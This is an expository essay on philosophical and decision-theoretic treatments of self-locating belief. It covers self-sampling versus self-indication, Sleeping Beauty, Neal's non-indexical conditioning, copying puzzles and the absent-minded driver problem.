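So the one-robot world has probability 1/2 on one approach and 1/3 on the other. The two approaches agree about u and w because each of those worlds contains three robots. The choice between Lopez's logic and the variable X makes no difference here. `sees(X, red)` is true at all three pairs, every robot would judge "my sensor sees red" to be Here, and both columns are legitimate probability distributions.

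The disagreement is about whether a robot's existence is like a sensor reading. If the factory floor has two places for robots, one stays empty in the one-robot world. If "my place is occupied" could have turned out false, like "my sensor sees red", then it favours the two-robot world by two to one, which is the self-indication answer. But while a robot can find that its sensor sees no red, it could never find that its place is empty, so someone who uses self-sampling alone can deny that the empty place was ever a possibility for this robot to rule out.

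A drawback of self-sampling alone is that its answers depend on who counts as an observer. Suppose 1,000 other machines exist in both worlds and see no red. If they belong to the reference class, the chance of being an observer that sees red is 1/1,001 in the one-robot world and 2/1,002 in the other. After reading red, the robot should then give the one-robot world a probability of about 0.334, instead of 1/2. With self-indication, as Neal shows, the reference class cancels out, provided it includes everyone who could have made the same observations. Then only the number of observers in each world who have the agent's data matters.

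This dependence on the reference class is Neal's main reason for rejecting the Doomsday Argument, which uses self-sampling to predict early human extinction. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is equally likely to be 100 billion or 100 trillion, and you are about the 60 billionth. If you are a random sample from all humans, your birth rank is a thousand times more likely under the smaller total, so the probability of the larger total falls from 1/2 to about 0.001. But if the reference class excludes descendants with computers in their brains, the argument may no longer count against a long future in which most people are like that. Neal finds it ridiculous that a decision about who counts as human should affect such a prediction.

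Self-indication restores the probability to 1/2 but has implausible results in other cases. Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" considers two cosmological theories that fit the ordinary evidence equally well, one predicting about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. Under self-indication, the philosopher favours the first theory by a trillion to one. Almost no experiment could change the philosopher's mind, because error or fraud would be a more likely explanation of a contrary result.

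### Sleeping Beauty

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) poses a similar problem about one person at different times. In the usual version, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that makes her forget the Monday awakening. Beauty knows the plan, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. The problem is what probability she should then give to heads.

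Her three possible awakenings correspond to the three pairs in the robot table. With self-sampling alone, the heads awakening has probability 1/2 and each tails awakening has probability 1/4. With self-indication, all three awakenings have probability 1/3. So the probability of heads is 1/2 with self-sampling alone and 1/3 with self-indication.

David Lewis argued in 2001 that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2 both on Sunday and on waking, because she knew she would wake however the coin landed and so learns nothing new. This assumes that her probabilities should change only in response to new evidence about the coin. But conditionalization, the usual rule for responding to evidence, never lowers a probability from 1, and Beauty was certain on Sunday that it was Sunday and is now certain that it is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally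 agree that the rule needs some amendment for beliefs of this kind, but they disagree about how to amend it.

One argument for 1/3 is that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of the awakenings would follow heads. Neal also considers a bet, offered at every awakening, that pays Beauty $2 if the coin landed tails and costs her $3 if it landed heads. If she assigns heads a probability of 1/3, she should accept, and she would make money over many repetitions. If she assigns it 1/2, she should apparently refuse. But a defender of 1/2 may say she should accept because she collects twice after tails, so the bet is less decisive than it looks.

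In another argument, someone then tells Beauty that it is Monday. This rules out one of the tails awakenings, so on the 1/2 view the probability of heads rises to 2/3. Neal finds this absurd, because Beauty has no relevant information that sets her apart from anyone else guessing the result of a fair coin toss. Bostrom, in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, rejects both standard answers in favour of a "hybrid" view. Neal reports that, on this view, Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday.

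Neal then adds a Prince, who sleeps in the same room. The researchers give him the drug too, but wake him on both days regardless of the coin. If he wakes and sees Beauty awake, he should give heads 1/3, because she is awake at one of his two awakenings after heads and at both after tails. Beauty has the same information and can discuss it with him, so if she insists on 1/2, she has to explain why the same evidence should lead them to different conclusions about a coin. They can agree using self-sampling alone if they put both people's awakenings in one reference class, but then they both give heads 2/5, and adding more companions would change the answer again.

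In Neal's version without memory loss, a sailor tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. On tails, he has a child with a different woman in each of two ports. On heads, he has a child only in the port that his guidebook lists first. A child who knows this but has not seen the guidebook can reason that their mother would have had a child with probability 1/2 after heads and certainly after tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

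The mother could have found herself childless, so she can rule out a possibility that nobody in the robot factory could. Beauty's case is in between, because if the coin lands heads, she exists on Tuesday but is asleep. If "Tuesday after heads" counts as a possibility she rules out by being awake, she starts with four equally likely cases and ends with three, one of them heads. If she was never going to consider anything on that Tuesday, it is less clear that waking rules it out.

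Lopez suggested that 1/2 is the probability of the zeroth-person statement that the coin landed heads, while 1/3 is the probability of a different, first-person statement, "my sensors will see the heads side of the coin". Peter Lewis had proposed something similar in *Credence and self-location* (2010), giving 1/2 to "the coin came up heads" and 1/3 to "the coin came up heads and it is Monday".

Once awake, Beauty knows that these last two statements are either both true or both false. They are true at the same one of her three alternatives, so no single probability distribution over those alternatives can give them different probabilities. Peter Lewis responds by denying that statements about the world are a special case of statements about the world and one's place in it. This conflicts with treating zeroth-person statements as those that are true at all of a world's pairs or none of them.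 Lopez, who claims that there are two separate kinds of probability, can accept the conflict. But a robot that assigns different probabilities to two statements it knows are either both true or both false still needs to know which probability to act on.

A commenter on Lopez's post objected that probability theory requires mutually exclusive outcomes, and that calling outcomes "first person" does not make them exclusive. After tails, the Tuesday awakening always follows the Monday awakening, so the commenter concluded that they cannot count as two separate outcomes alongside heads.

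Beauty's three alternatives are mutually exclusive, because today cannot be both Monday and Tuesday, even though the researchers can wake her on both days. Similarly, X cannot be both robot 1 and robot 2, although both robots exist in w. The three alternatives may still have unequal probabilities, so defenders of 1/3 need a further argument for making them equal.

### Neal's "someone has exactly these experiences"

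Neal wants to avoid both assumptions. In his method, full non-indexical conditioning, agents use everything they know, including every detail of their memories, except the fact that the memories are theirs. The evidence is then that someone has exactly these memories and experiences, which a formula with a bound X can express. This is the strongest argument for doing without a free variable, because the only problem with "some robot sees red" may be that it leaves out too much detail.

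In one of Neal's examples, you take part in an experiment that is equally likely to have any number of subjects from 1 to 20. Each subject tosses a coin three times in a separate room, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you consider only that some subject got this sequence, the probability that there are 20 subjects is 0.069. Neal thinks this is wrong. Your chance of getting the sequence is the same however many subjects there are, but you were more likely to be a subject if there were many places to fill. Given both facts, the probability of 20 subjects is 20/210, or about 0.095.

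Now suppose you take into account that some subject got this sequence and also has your age, hair colour, education and opinion of rice pudding. Hardly anyone fits that description, so each additional subject adds almost the same small amount to the chance that somebody does. The probability of 20 subjects is therefore about 0.095 again, so you get the indexical answer without using "I".

Suppose each agent independently has a chance ε of having a particular set of experiences. In a world with N agents, the chance that at least one has them is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. If Nε is small, this is close to Nε, so learning that at least one agent has them favours worlds in proportion to their number of agents, as self-indication does. If Nε is large, the chance is close to 1 and adding agents barely changes it.

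A robot with ten on/off sensors has 1,024 possible experiences. If they are all equally likely, ε is about 0.001. The table uses this value and assumes two worlds that start with equal probability. It shows the probability of the smaller world after the robot takes its readings into account.

| Agents in the two worlds | Self-sampling alone | Neal's method | With self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|
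| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 100 and 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 and 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 and 1,000,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

The method also works for u and w if the robots have enough sensors. With ten additional sensors that give random readings, conditioning on "some robot sees red and has exactly these other readings" raises the probability of w to almost exactly 2/3. With only the red sensor, the probability of w stays at 1/2.

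Neal argues that his method agrees with self-indication for human beings, because there are far more possible sets of human memories than observers. If each of a brain's 100 billion neurons stored just one bit, the number of possible sets of memories would have about 30 billion digits. He estimates that there would be only about 10⁴² observers even if every star in the observable universe had a planet with life. The presumptuous philosopher's preference for more observers therefore remains, but it stops growing once a universe is big enough that someone with the philosopher's memories almost certainly exists.

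Neal applies the method to Beauty by noting that her awakenings would differ in small ways. A fly might crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. After tails there are two chances for her exact experiences to occur, so heads gets 1/3. If the two awakenings were identical, tails would provide no second chance, and heads would get 1/2. Neal thinks such exact repetition may be impossible in principle for a person. A programmer could arrange it for a simple robot by resetting its memory and repeating its inputs.

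Neal also says that to obtain self-sampling alone, one would have to assume that each observer, or each awakening, has a unique "essence" and in some sense knows what it is. A second awakening would then not raise the chance that *this* one occurs, because the second would have a different essence. He considers such essences mystical. They resemble the identities that Stalnaker needs to distinguish worlds where the two gods have merely changed places.

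Neal's method gives probabilities only for worlds. A robot that has read red in w cannot use it to find the probability of being robot 1, because Neal leaves out the information that the readings are the robot's own. This is true even if a complete description of w shows which robot has exactly those readings.

### Many copies of the same data

Neal at first considers only universes too small to be likely to contain exact duplicates of an observer. *Science in a Very Large Universe* (Srednicki and Hartle, 2009) considers universes so large that all the data human scientists have ever recorded almost certainly occur in many places. The statement "someone has exactly these data" is then almost certain under any theory that allows those data, so it cannot help scientists choose between such theories.

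They distinguish third-person predictions, about what the universe contains, from first-person predictions, about what "we" will observe. To derive first-person predictions from third-person ones, they add a "xerographic distribution", written ξ, which gives the probability that we are each particular copy, as q₁, q₂ and q₃ do for the robots. They argue that quantum theory cannot supply ξ, because a theory of the whole universe contains no information about which copy is us. Physicists therefore have to test the theory and ξ together. Srednicki and Hartle (2010), in *The Xerographic Distribution*, add that only an observer outside the universe could completely verify the theory's third-person predictions. *The Observer Strikes Back* (2015) likewise treats ξ as an extra assumption about how typical we are among the copies.

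Their simplest model resembles the robot example. A universe goes through N cycles. Each cycle is entirely red or entirely blue and has the same chance p of containing an observer. On one theory every cycle is red, and on another only some are. We observe red. If R cycles are red, the chance that at least one observer sees red is 1 − (1 − p)ᴿ, which has the same form as Neal's expression. This chance is close to 1 on both theories if each has enough red cycles.

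Suppose the second theory makes half the cycles red, the theories begin with equal probability, and there are a great many cycles.

| What the calculation uses | Chance of the observation if all cycles are red | If half are red | Resulting probability of "all red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some observer sees red | about 1 | about 1 | 1/2 |
| We are equally likely to be any observer who sees red | about 1 | about 1 | 1/2 |
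| We are equally likely to be any observer | about 1 | about 1/2 | 2/3 |

Leaving X free therefore does not help if ξ covers only observers who have the same data as we do. Hartle, Hawking and Hertog (2010), in *The No-Boundary Measure in the Regime of Eternal Inflation*, find the same for a universe with n copies of our data. Each copy has probability 1/n of being us, and summing over the n copies cancels the 1/n, which leaves the probability that at least one copy exists. So self-sampling gives the same answer as Neal's bound variable when the reference class contains only observers with exactly the same experiences.

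Elga holds that rationality requires equal probabilities for indistinguishable agents in one world. Srednicki and Hartle treat an equal ξ as only one possible hypothesis, which they would reject in some cosmological models. In these models, random fluctuations eventually produce endless "Boltzmann brains". A small fraction of them have exactly our data, including false memories of a long past, but these still far outnumber ordinary observers with the same data. If we are equally likely to be any observer with our data, we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains and should expect our next observations to be disordered. Srednicki and Hartle instead choose a ξ that favours observers near the Big Bang. This choice yields ordinary scientific predictions, and they count the success of those predictions as support for it.

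How much support it provides is open to question. Suppose we know that only half the cycles in the red and blue model are red. Assuming that we are typical of observers who see red makes our observation of red certain, while assuming that we are typical of all observers gives it a probability of about 1/2. The observation favours the first assumption by two to one, but Srednicki and Hartle admit that this is trivial because the assumption already includes the result. New observations are a better test, but once scientists have recorded the results, the records become part of their data, and in an endless universe some Boltzmann brains will have the same records.

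## Time, copying and "I will see red"

To test a theory with new observations, an agent has to make predictions such as "I will see red". The formula `sees(X, red)` cannot express this prediction, because it is true or false of an agent at the present moment. In the comments on *0th Person and 1st Person Logic*, Wei Dai asked Lopez how her theory gives meaning to such statements. She answered that future selves complicate matters and that she understood this case less well.

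### Which later agent is "I"

The model can easily include time by replacing world-agent pairs with triples of a world, an agent and a time, as in Lespérance and Levesque's logic. "I will see red" is then true of robot 1 at noon if robot 1 sees red later. But suppose robot 1 wonders at noon what it will see, and at one o'clock an engineer scans it, dismantles it and builds two robots with its memory. One then sees red and the other green. The triples describe all of these events but don't determine whether either new robot is robot 1.

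The model therefore needs a further relation, `continues(Y, X)`, where X and Y are agents at particular times and Y is a later stage of X. "I will see red" then becomes `∃Y (continues(Y, X) ∧ sees(Y, red))`. Cubefox proposed a formula of this kind, with a relation called "WillBecome". X is still free, so the robots can still disagree about the formula, but somebody has to define `continues`.

Lopez suggested defining it by memory. Her robot has an extra sensor that stores its exact experience from the moment before. The robot finds its future selves by searching its model of the world for agents that remember its present experience. So her logic needs a continuation relation just as X does.

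The two approaches differ in what the relation can connect. In w, robots 1 and 2 both see red. Suppose that a moment later, with no copying, robot 1 sees green and robot 2 sees red again. Both now remember seeing red, so under Lopez's rule each robot would have given "I will see green" a probability of 1/2. That probability is sensible for a robot that cannot tell whether it is robot 1 or robot 2. But the statement was true of robot 1 and false of robot 2, and a relation between experiences cannot express this. With X, the designer can define `continues` by memory or by sameness of body, and if it is defined by sameness of body, the formula is true only of robot 1.

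Even with a well-defined relation, we must choose how to treat Y when an agent has two continuations. With ∃Y, "I will see red" and "I will see green" are both true of the scanned robot, while with ∀Y ("every continuation of mine sees red") both are false. Prior described a third option, Ockhamism, in which a statement about the future is true or false only relative to one branch of the future. This amounts to leaving Y free, as the commenter did with X.

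### Updating "it is now noon"

Even a robot that nobody copies needs the relation to keep its beliefs about the time up to date. Ordinary conditioning on evidence E eliminates the possibilities where E is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This works for statements that stay true or stay false. But "It is now noon" is true for only a minute, and a robot that was certain of it at noon and updated only by conditioning would remain certain all afternoon, just as Sleeping Beauty would remain certain that it was Sunday.

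The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2015), in *Belief update across fission*, repairs the rule by adding a step:

1. Move the probability of each possibility to its successor, the next point in that agent's history.
2. Condition on the new evidence.

If each possibility has exactly one successor, the new probability of A after learning E is the old probability that A would be true next, given that E would be true next. For example, suppose a lamp turns red at noon and stays red. A robot that has not looked at the lamp is unsure of the time. A minute later, the robot looks and sees red.

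| Possible time | Old probability | Successor | Lamp at the successor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:58 | 0.5 | 11:59 | off | 0 |
| 11:59 | 0.4 | 12:00 | red | 0.8 |
| 12:00 | 0.1 | 12:01 | red | 0.2 |

Without the shift, the robot would eliminate 11:58 and 11:59 and become certain that it is noon.

The shift can be longer or shorter than one minute. In *Changing minds in a changing world*, Schwarz moves each possibility forward to the next point where information arrives. A robot that goes into standby without knowing for how long can therefore move each possibility forward to the time when the robot wakes in that possibility. Schwarz points out that evidence about how much time has passed then needs no special rule.

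Schwarz gives a counterexample to the alternative of conditioning only on zeroth-person information and working out one's own position afresh each time. It comes from quantum physics but works equally well with copying. Suppose a robot thinks it 50% likely that engineers will copy it, showing red to one of the resulting robots and green to the other. Otherwise they will leave it alone and toss a coin to decide which colour to show it. The robot then sees red. "Some robot with my memories sees red" rules out only the case where a single robot sees green, so the probability of copying rises to 2/3. Seeing green would also have raised it to 2/3, so the robot could have predicted the increase before looking. With X free, seeing red also rules out being the copy that sees green, and the probability stays at 1/2.

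This is a problem for Neal's method, which uses "someone has exactly these experiences" as evidence. *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* likewise objects that, under both this method and the self-indication assumption, an agent can know for certain which way its probability will move.

Schwarz also argues that the predictable increase costs money. At first the robot should regard as fair a bet that wins $3 if there is no copying and loses $3 if there is. After seeing either colour, it should regard as fair a bet that wins $2 if there was copying and loses $4 if there was not. Together the two bets lose $1 in either case. But if there was copying, two robots take the later bet, and the pooled result of all three bets is a gain of $1. Schwarz concedes this and shows that someone who pools payoffs can also construct a sure loss against his own rule. He replies that agents who each bet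 sensibly for themselves can still lose as a group. The argument therefore depends on whether a robot should add up what its copies win.

In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz says that he and Christopher Meacham arrived at the same replacement for conditioning, but he doesn't think they have convinced anyone. He blames a widespread view that rational belief depends only on present evidence, so no rule should link past beliefs directly to present ones. He objects that if present evidence meant sensory input, people would have to suspend most beliefs about their surroundings whenever they closed their eyes. *Person moments make sense of anthropics* keeps ordinary conditioning by treating a person as a series of momentary agents, each learning from the beliefs of the one before. These agents still need to know whom they follow, which is the continuation relation in reverse.

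Sleeping Beauty remains a hard case for the repaired rule. If applied literally, the rule would make her certain on Monday that it is Monday and, after tails, certain on Tuesday that it is Tuesday. The drug prevents this by giving her the same beliefs at both awakenings. Schwarz compares the drug to copying, since her Sunday beliefs have two successors after tails. He gives heads a probability of 1/2.

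### Dai's copying puzzle

Dai put an old puzzle to Lopez. Researchers copy you at time 1, then show the original the letter O and the copy the letter C. At time 2 they copy the copy. The original now sees OO, the first copy sees CO and the new copy sees CC. At time 0, what is your probability for "I will see X", where X is O, C, OO, CO or CC?

Lopez worked out an answer from her memory rule:

1. Two people at time 1 remember your experience at time 0. One sees O and the other sees C, so each letter gets 1/2. (Lopez notes that her theory does not require this equal division.)
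2. Only one person at time 2 remembers seeing O, and that person sees OO, so OO gets 1/2.
3. Two people at time 2 remember seeing C. Each gets half of the remaining 1/2, so CO and CC get 1/4 each.

Dai objected that the three people at time 2 seem equally real and equally you, but the rule gives the original twice the weight of each of the others. Dai then changed the procedure in three ways that leave the same three people at the end, seeing the same letters.

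| Procedure | O | C | OO | CO | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai's original version | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Researchers make both copies at time 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Nobody sees a letter at time 1 | – | – | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Researchers make 999 copies, show them all C and delete 998 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.4995 | 0.4995 |

If nobody sees a letter at time 1, the original and the copy have the same experience at that time. All three people remember that experience at time 2, so the rule divides the probability equally among them. In the version with 999 copies, the survivor remembers seeing C and so gets the whole 0.999. When the researchers copy the survivor, the rule divides that 0.999 equally.

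Suppose OO is an unpleasant experience and CO and CC are pleasant. If avoiding OO is worth $100 to you and you follow the rule, you should pay up to about $17 to have the researchers withhold the letters at time 1, and almost $50 to have them make and delete 998 extra copies. Neither change affects what anyone experiences at time 2. Dai called such payments pointless at best from the zeroth-person point of view, but added that every other approach Dai knew of also had problems.

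### Other ways to divide the probability

Much of the trouble comes from defining continuation by memory of an experience. The surviving copy's memory of C fits all 999 copies equally well, so the survivor counts as the continuation of every one of them. If continuation instead means having the same body, the survivor is the continuation of only one copy.

Schwarz's rule uses a relation between agents. In his main example, a machine will scan Fred, destroy him and rebuild him on a moon called Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, it will also build a second Fred on a moon called Tuesday. When a possibility has several successors, Schwarz divides its probability among them by weights he calls transition probabilities. With equal weights, Fred should give probability 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two tails cases when he wakes up. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz adds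 that if the coin lands tails, the machine destroys the Fred on the moon Monday the following night. A Fred who wakes up again should rule out having been that one, so his probability for heads rises to 2/3.

In Dai's case of 999 copies, this method first gives each of the 1,000 people at time 1 a probability of 0.001. Deleting 998 copies leaves the original and one copy with equal probabilities, so OO has probability 1/2 given that you survive. Making and deleting copies no longer helps you avoid OO, though it gives you a 99.8% chance of deletion. Withholding the letters makes no difference either. The original and the copy each have probability 1/2 at time 1, and the copy's half is divided in two at time 2.

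This view gives three people with indistinguishable experiences in one world probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, contrary to Elga's principle of equal division. Schwarz accepts this conflict. If the three had 1/3 each, the probability of being on the copy's branch would have risen from 1/2 to 2/3 without any evidence.

His method with equal weights still gives 1/3 when the researchers make both copies at time 1. *The I-Less Eye*, a post by rwallace, shows how awkward this is. A customer orders 99 copies of himself, and only the original will keep his property. If a machine makes them one at a time, his chance of remaining the original halves with each copy and ends up at 0.5⁹⁹, which is practically zero. If it makes them all at once, his chance is 1%. He pays extra for a machine that is supposed to make them all at once, but a friend then points out that it takes nearly three milliseconds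 per copy. The post concludes that such questions have no unique answer, just as there may be none to whether a virus is alive.

Giving everyone who exists at time 2 an equal share would avoid this dependence on timing. But in Dai's original version, someone at time 1 who had not yet seen a letter would then have to think it twice as likely that they were the copy, because of a second copying that had not happened and might still be cancelled by the researchers. *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* finds a similar oddity in the self-sampling assumption, under which a decision can change the probability of past events.

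A commenter on Lopez's post thought the answer depends on what copying does. The commenter accepted probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if copying splits one person into two. But if it leaves you as you are and creates a clone, the commenter thought you should expect OO with certainty, because nothing could move you into the clone's body. This second view removes any reason to pay for Dai's variations. However, it does not help someone at time 1 who has not seen a letter and does not know whether they are the original, and it gives no answer for Fred, whose original body the machine destroys.

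The table shows the probability of OO under each rule.

| Rule | Original version | Both copies at time 1 | No letters at time 1 | 999 copies, 998 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez's memory rule | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.001 |
| Schwarz's rule with equal weights | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2, if you survive |
| Equal shares for everyone at time 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The original stays the original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

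A model with X can use any of these rules once the designer specifies the continuation relation and the weights. Lopez's logic can use her own rule, and it could give everyone at time 2 an equal share if the robot's memory went back two steps. The other two rules treat people with identical experiences differently, so they require more than sets of experiences.

### Denying that there is a probability

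Another commenter on Lopez's post denied that consistent probabilities exist when you expect copies of your mental state. The commenter compared a case where a coin determines how likely a single robot is to end up in a green room or a red one with a case where heads produces 99 copies in green rooms and one in a red room, and tails does the reverse. The single robot sees red because of a physical process that could have put it in the green room. The commenter argued that nothing similar explains why one copy sees red, since no process could have turned that copy into one that sees green.

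This view seems too strong for beliefs that a copy forms after waking up. If the engineers repeated the second experiment many times, 99% of the copies in green rooms would be right to guess heads. The view is more plausible for predictions made before the copying, when the robot may know everything that will happen and there is no fact about its future for it to be uncertain of. Schwarz similarly thinks that Ockhamist models add spurious uncertainty before the copying, although his rule gives the same beliefs afterwards with or without these models.

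A commenter on *The I-Less Eye* expected to be both the original and the copy after one copying, each with probability 100%. Probabilities of exclusive outcomes cannot add up to 200%, but the claim makes sense if it is read with ∃Y. "Some continuation of mine is the original" and "some continuation of mine is the copy" are both certain, and they do not exclude each other.

In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, which Dai linked to as a past discussion of these difficulties, Yudkowsky considers giving up the rule that probabilities chain from one time to the next. In Dai's version with 999 copies, one could then give C a probability of 0.999 at time 1 and still give OO 1/3 at time 2, even though everyone who sees O goes on to see OO. Yudkowsky is reluctant to accept this. He also considers rejecting the idea of a personal future, which would make it meaningless to expect to wake up tomorrow as oneself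 and not as Britney Spears. On that view, `continues` does not correspond to anything real, and "I will see red" has no more meaning in Lopez's logic than it has with X.

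## Choosing without knowing which decision point one occupies

An agent that has lost track of its position may still have to act. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe an absent-minded man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads into a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one, he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

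### Second thoughts at the exit

Any plan he makes in the bar has to prescribe the same thing for both exits. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by leaving the matter to chance each time. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

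The driver's expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. He has to randomize separately at each exit, because a single coin toss in the bar could only choose between always exiting and always continuing, and neither gets him home.

Now he is at an exit, following this plan. Let X stand for the decision point he occupies, so that its possible values are the two exits. In 300 trips he would reach the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times, so his credence that X is the first exit should be 3/5. (This method counts visits, as the usual argument for 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem counts awakenings.)

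Suppose he reconsiders p. If he is at the first exit, a new p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. Weighting these by his credences gives

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 8/5 + 6p/5 − 9p²/5.

The best choice is now p = 1/3, which has an expected value of 9/5, compared with 8/5 for p = 2/3. He therefore wants to abandon his plan of p = 2/3, although he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit and his preferences have not changed.

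If he reasoned this way on every trip, he would do worse, because continuing with probability 1/3 at both exits has an expected payoff of only 1. Adopting that plan would also raise his credence that he is at the first exit to 3/4, and the same calculation would then give a probability of 1/2. The calculation gives the probability he already uses only at p = 4/9, where the expected payoff is about 1.19.

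Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. In their view, the driver can determine only what he does at his current exit, and should take his behaviour at the other exit as given, for example by supposing that he will follow the plan there.

- If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so he expects 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- If he continues now from the first exit, he can expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 at the second. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Altogether he expects 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

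He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had included this calculation in their own paper but did not regard it as the only reasonable way to think at an exit.

### What "my choice" covers

Both calculations use the same credences and payoffs, but they differ over which decision points a new choice affects. Let c(Y) be the probability of continuing at exit Y. On the single-point view, the driver chooses only c(X). In the calculation that recommends 1/3, he chooses c(Y) for X and every later exit, while any earlier exit keeps its old value. "My choice" therefore refers to a choice at X in the first case and to a quantified range of choices in the second.

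In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein respond to the objection that a driver would need wizardry to control his choice at a later exit. They find it equally mysterious that he should treat a change of mind as a single event when he will face identical circumstances later. Both positions have some merit, because the description of the exits leaves open whether a decision at one carries over to the next.

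Their reply also describes a case where it does carry over. A computer program chooses the driver's action at each exit. He can type Y to accept its choice, or N to replace the program permanently with one that has a different probability of continuing. Suppose the program continues with probability 2/3 and the replacement with probability 1/3. For a driver who has always typed Y until now, typing N is worth 9/5 and typing Y is worth 8/5, as in the calculation above.

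But a driver who always types N will do so at the first exit, and will get only 1. If he can also randomize between the keys, his best plan is to type N a quarter of the time. This is worth 11/8, slightly more than the original 4/3, because the replacement program carries some information from the first exit to the second. The two keys thus give him an action that the original driver lacks, and a good plan made in the bar would already use it.

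Itzhak Gilboa proposed assigning the two exits to separate agents, each equally likely to come first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. If both must follow the same rule, they continue with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. This has an expected payoff of 2, because the agent who continues comes first half the time. The driver cannot copy this arrangement because he would need to know at each exit which agent he was, and "the agent at X" describes both.

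### Matching credences to choices

The driver's indifference at exactly p = 2/3 follows from how his payoff depends on the probability of continuing at each exit. Suppose he could set separate probabilities, p₁ and p₂, for continuing at the two exits. His expected payoff, as calculated in the bar, would be 4p₁ − 3p₁p₂. This changes at a rate of 4 − 3p₂ as p₁ increases and −3p₁ as p₂ increases. When both probabilities equal p, the rates add up to 4 − 6p, which is also the slope of 4p − 3p².

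At an exit, the driver compares continuing with exiting. Continuing gains 4 − 3p if he is at the first exit and loses 3 if he is at the second. His credences are 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p), so the expected gain is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), which is zero exactly where the slope of the advance payoff is zero. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, state the general rule that multiplying the single-point value of an action by the expected number of visits gives the slope of the advance payoff with respect to that action's probability.

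The result depends on counting visits. With self-sampling alone, the exits reached on each trip would share that trip's probability equally. Under the 2/3 plan, a third of trips end at the first exit and the rest reach both exits, so the credence in the first exit is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. With these credences, continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting only 4/3, so a driver who considers only the present exit will always continue.

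Tewolde and colleagues call the method that counts visits "thirding" and the one that counts trips "double halving", after the rival answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem. They also distinguish causal from evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, the driver evaluates a choice by what it causes, and he treats it as affecting only the present exit. Under evidential decision theory, he treats the choice as evidence of what he does at every exit, including any he has already passed. The table shows what a driver who set out with p = 2/3 would do under each combination of counting method and decision theory.

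| Credences | The choice covers this exit only | The choice covers every exit |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | Is indifferent, so 2/3 stands | Changes to about 0.53 |
| Double halving | Always continues | Keeps 2/3 |

The bottom right entry needs no new calculation because every trip reaches an exit. Arriving at one therefore does not change the probabilities of the trips, and the driver maximizes 4p − 3p², as he did in the bar.

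*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) explains the error at the top right of the table with an agent who wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Choosing Left pays 5 after heads, and choosing Right pays 2 at each awakening after tails. In advance, Left has the higher expected payoff, at 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 against 1/2 × 4 = 2 for Right. But an evidential thirder, once awake, compares 1/3 × 5 with 2/3 × 4 and chooses Right. The thirder has counted the extra awakening twice, once in the credence and once in the payoff. A causal halver, at the bottom left, makes the opposite mistake and leaves the extra awakening out of both.

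Counting visits also changes the value the driver places on his trip. Grove and Halpern pointed out that in the bar he values it at 4/3 and would accept that amount to stay there, but at an exit he values it at 8/5 and would refuse the same offer. Trips that reach the second exit are the only ones that pay anything, and they count twice in the 8/5 figure. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a similar change for a passenger who makes no decisions. The car leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two exits. At the start, the probability that it will leave at the first exit is 1/2. When the passenger notices an exit, counting visits reduces this probability to 1/3, even though the passenger was certain to reach an exit.

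### Plans that survive at the exit but are not the best

Tewolde and colleagues report general results from a 2022 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer on de se choice, which is choice by an agent that does not know which decision point it occupies. If a plan is the best one to adopt in advance, an evidential double halver who reconsiders it at a decision point has no reason to depart from it. If an evidential double halver has no reason to depart from a plan, neither does a causal thirder. Neither implication holds in reverse.

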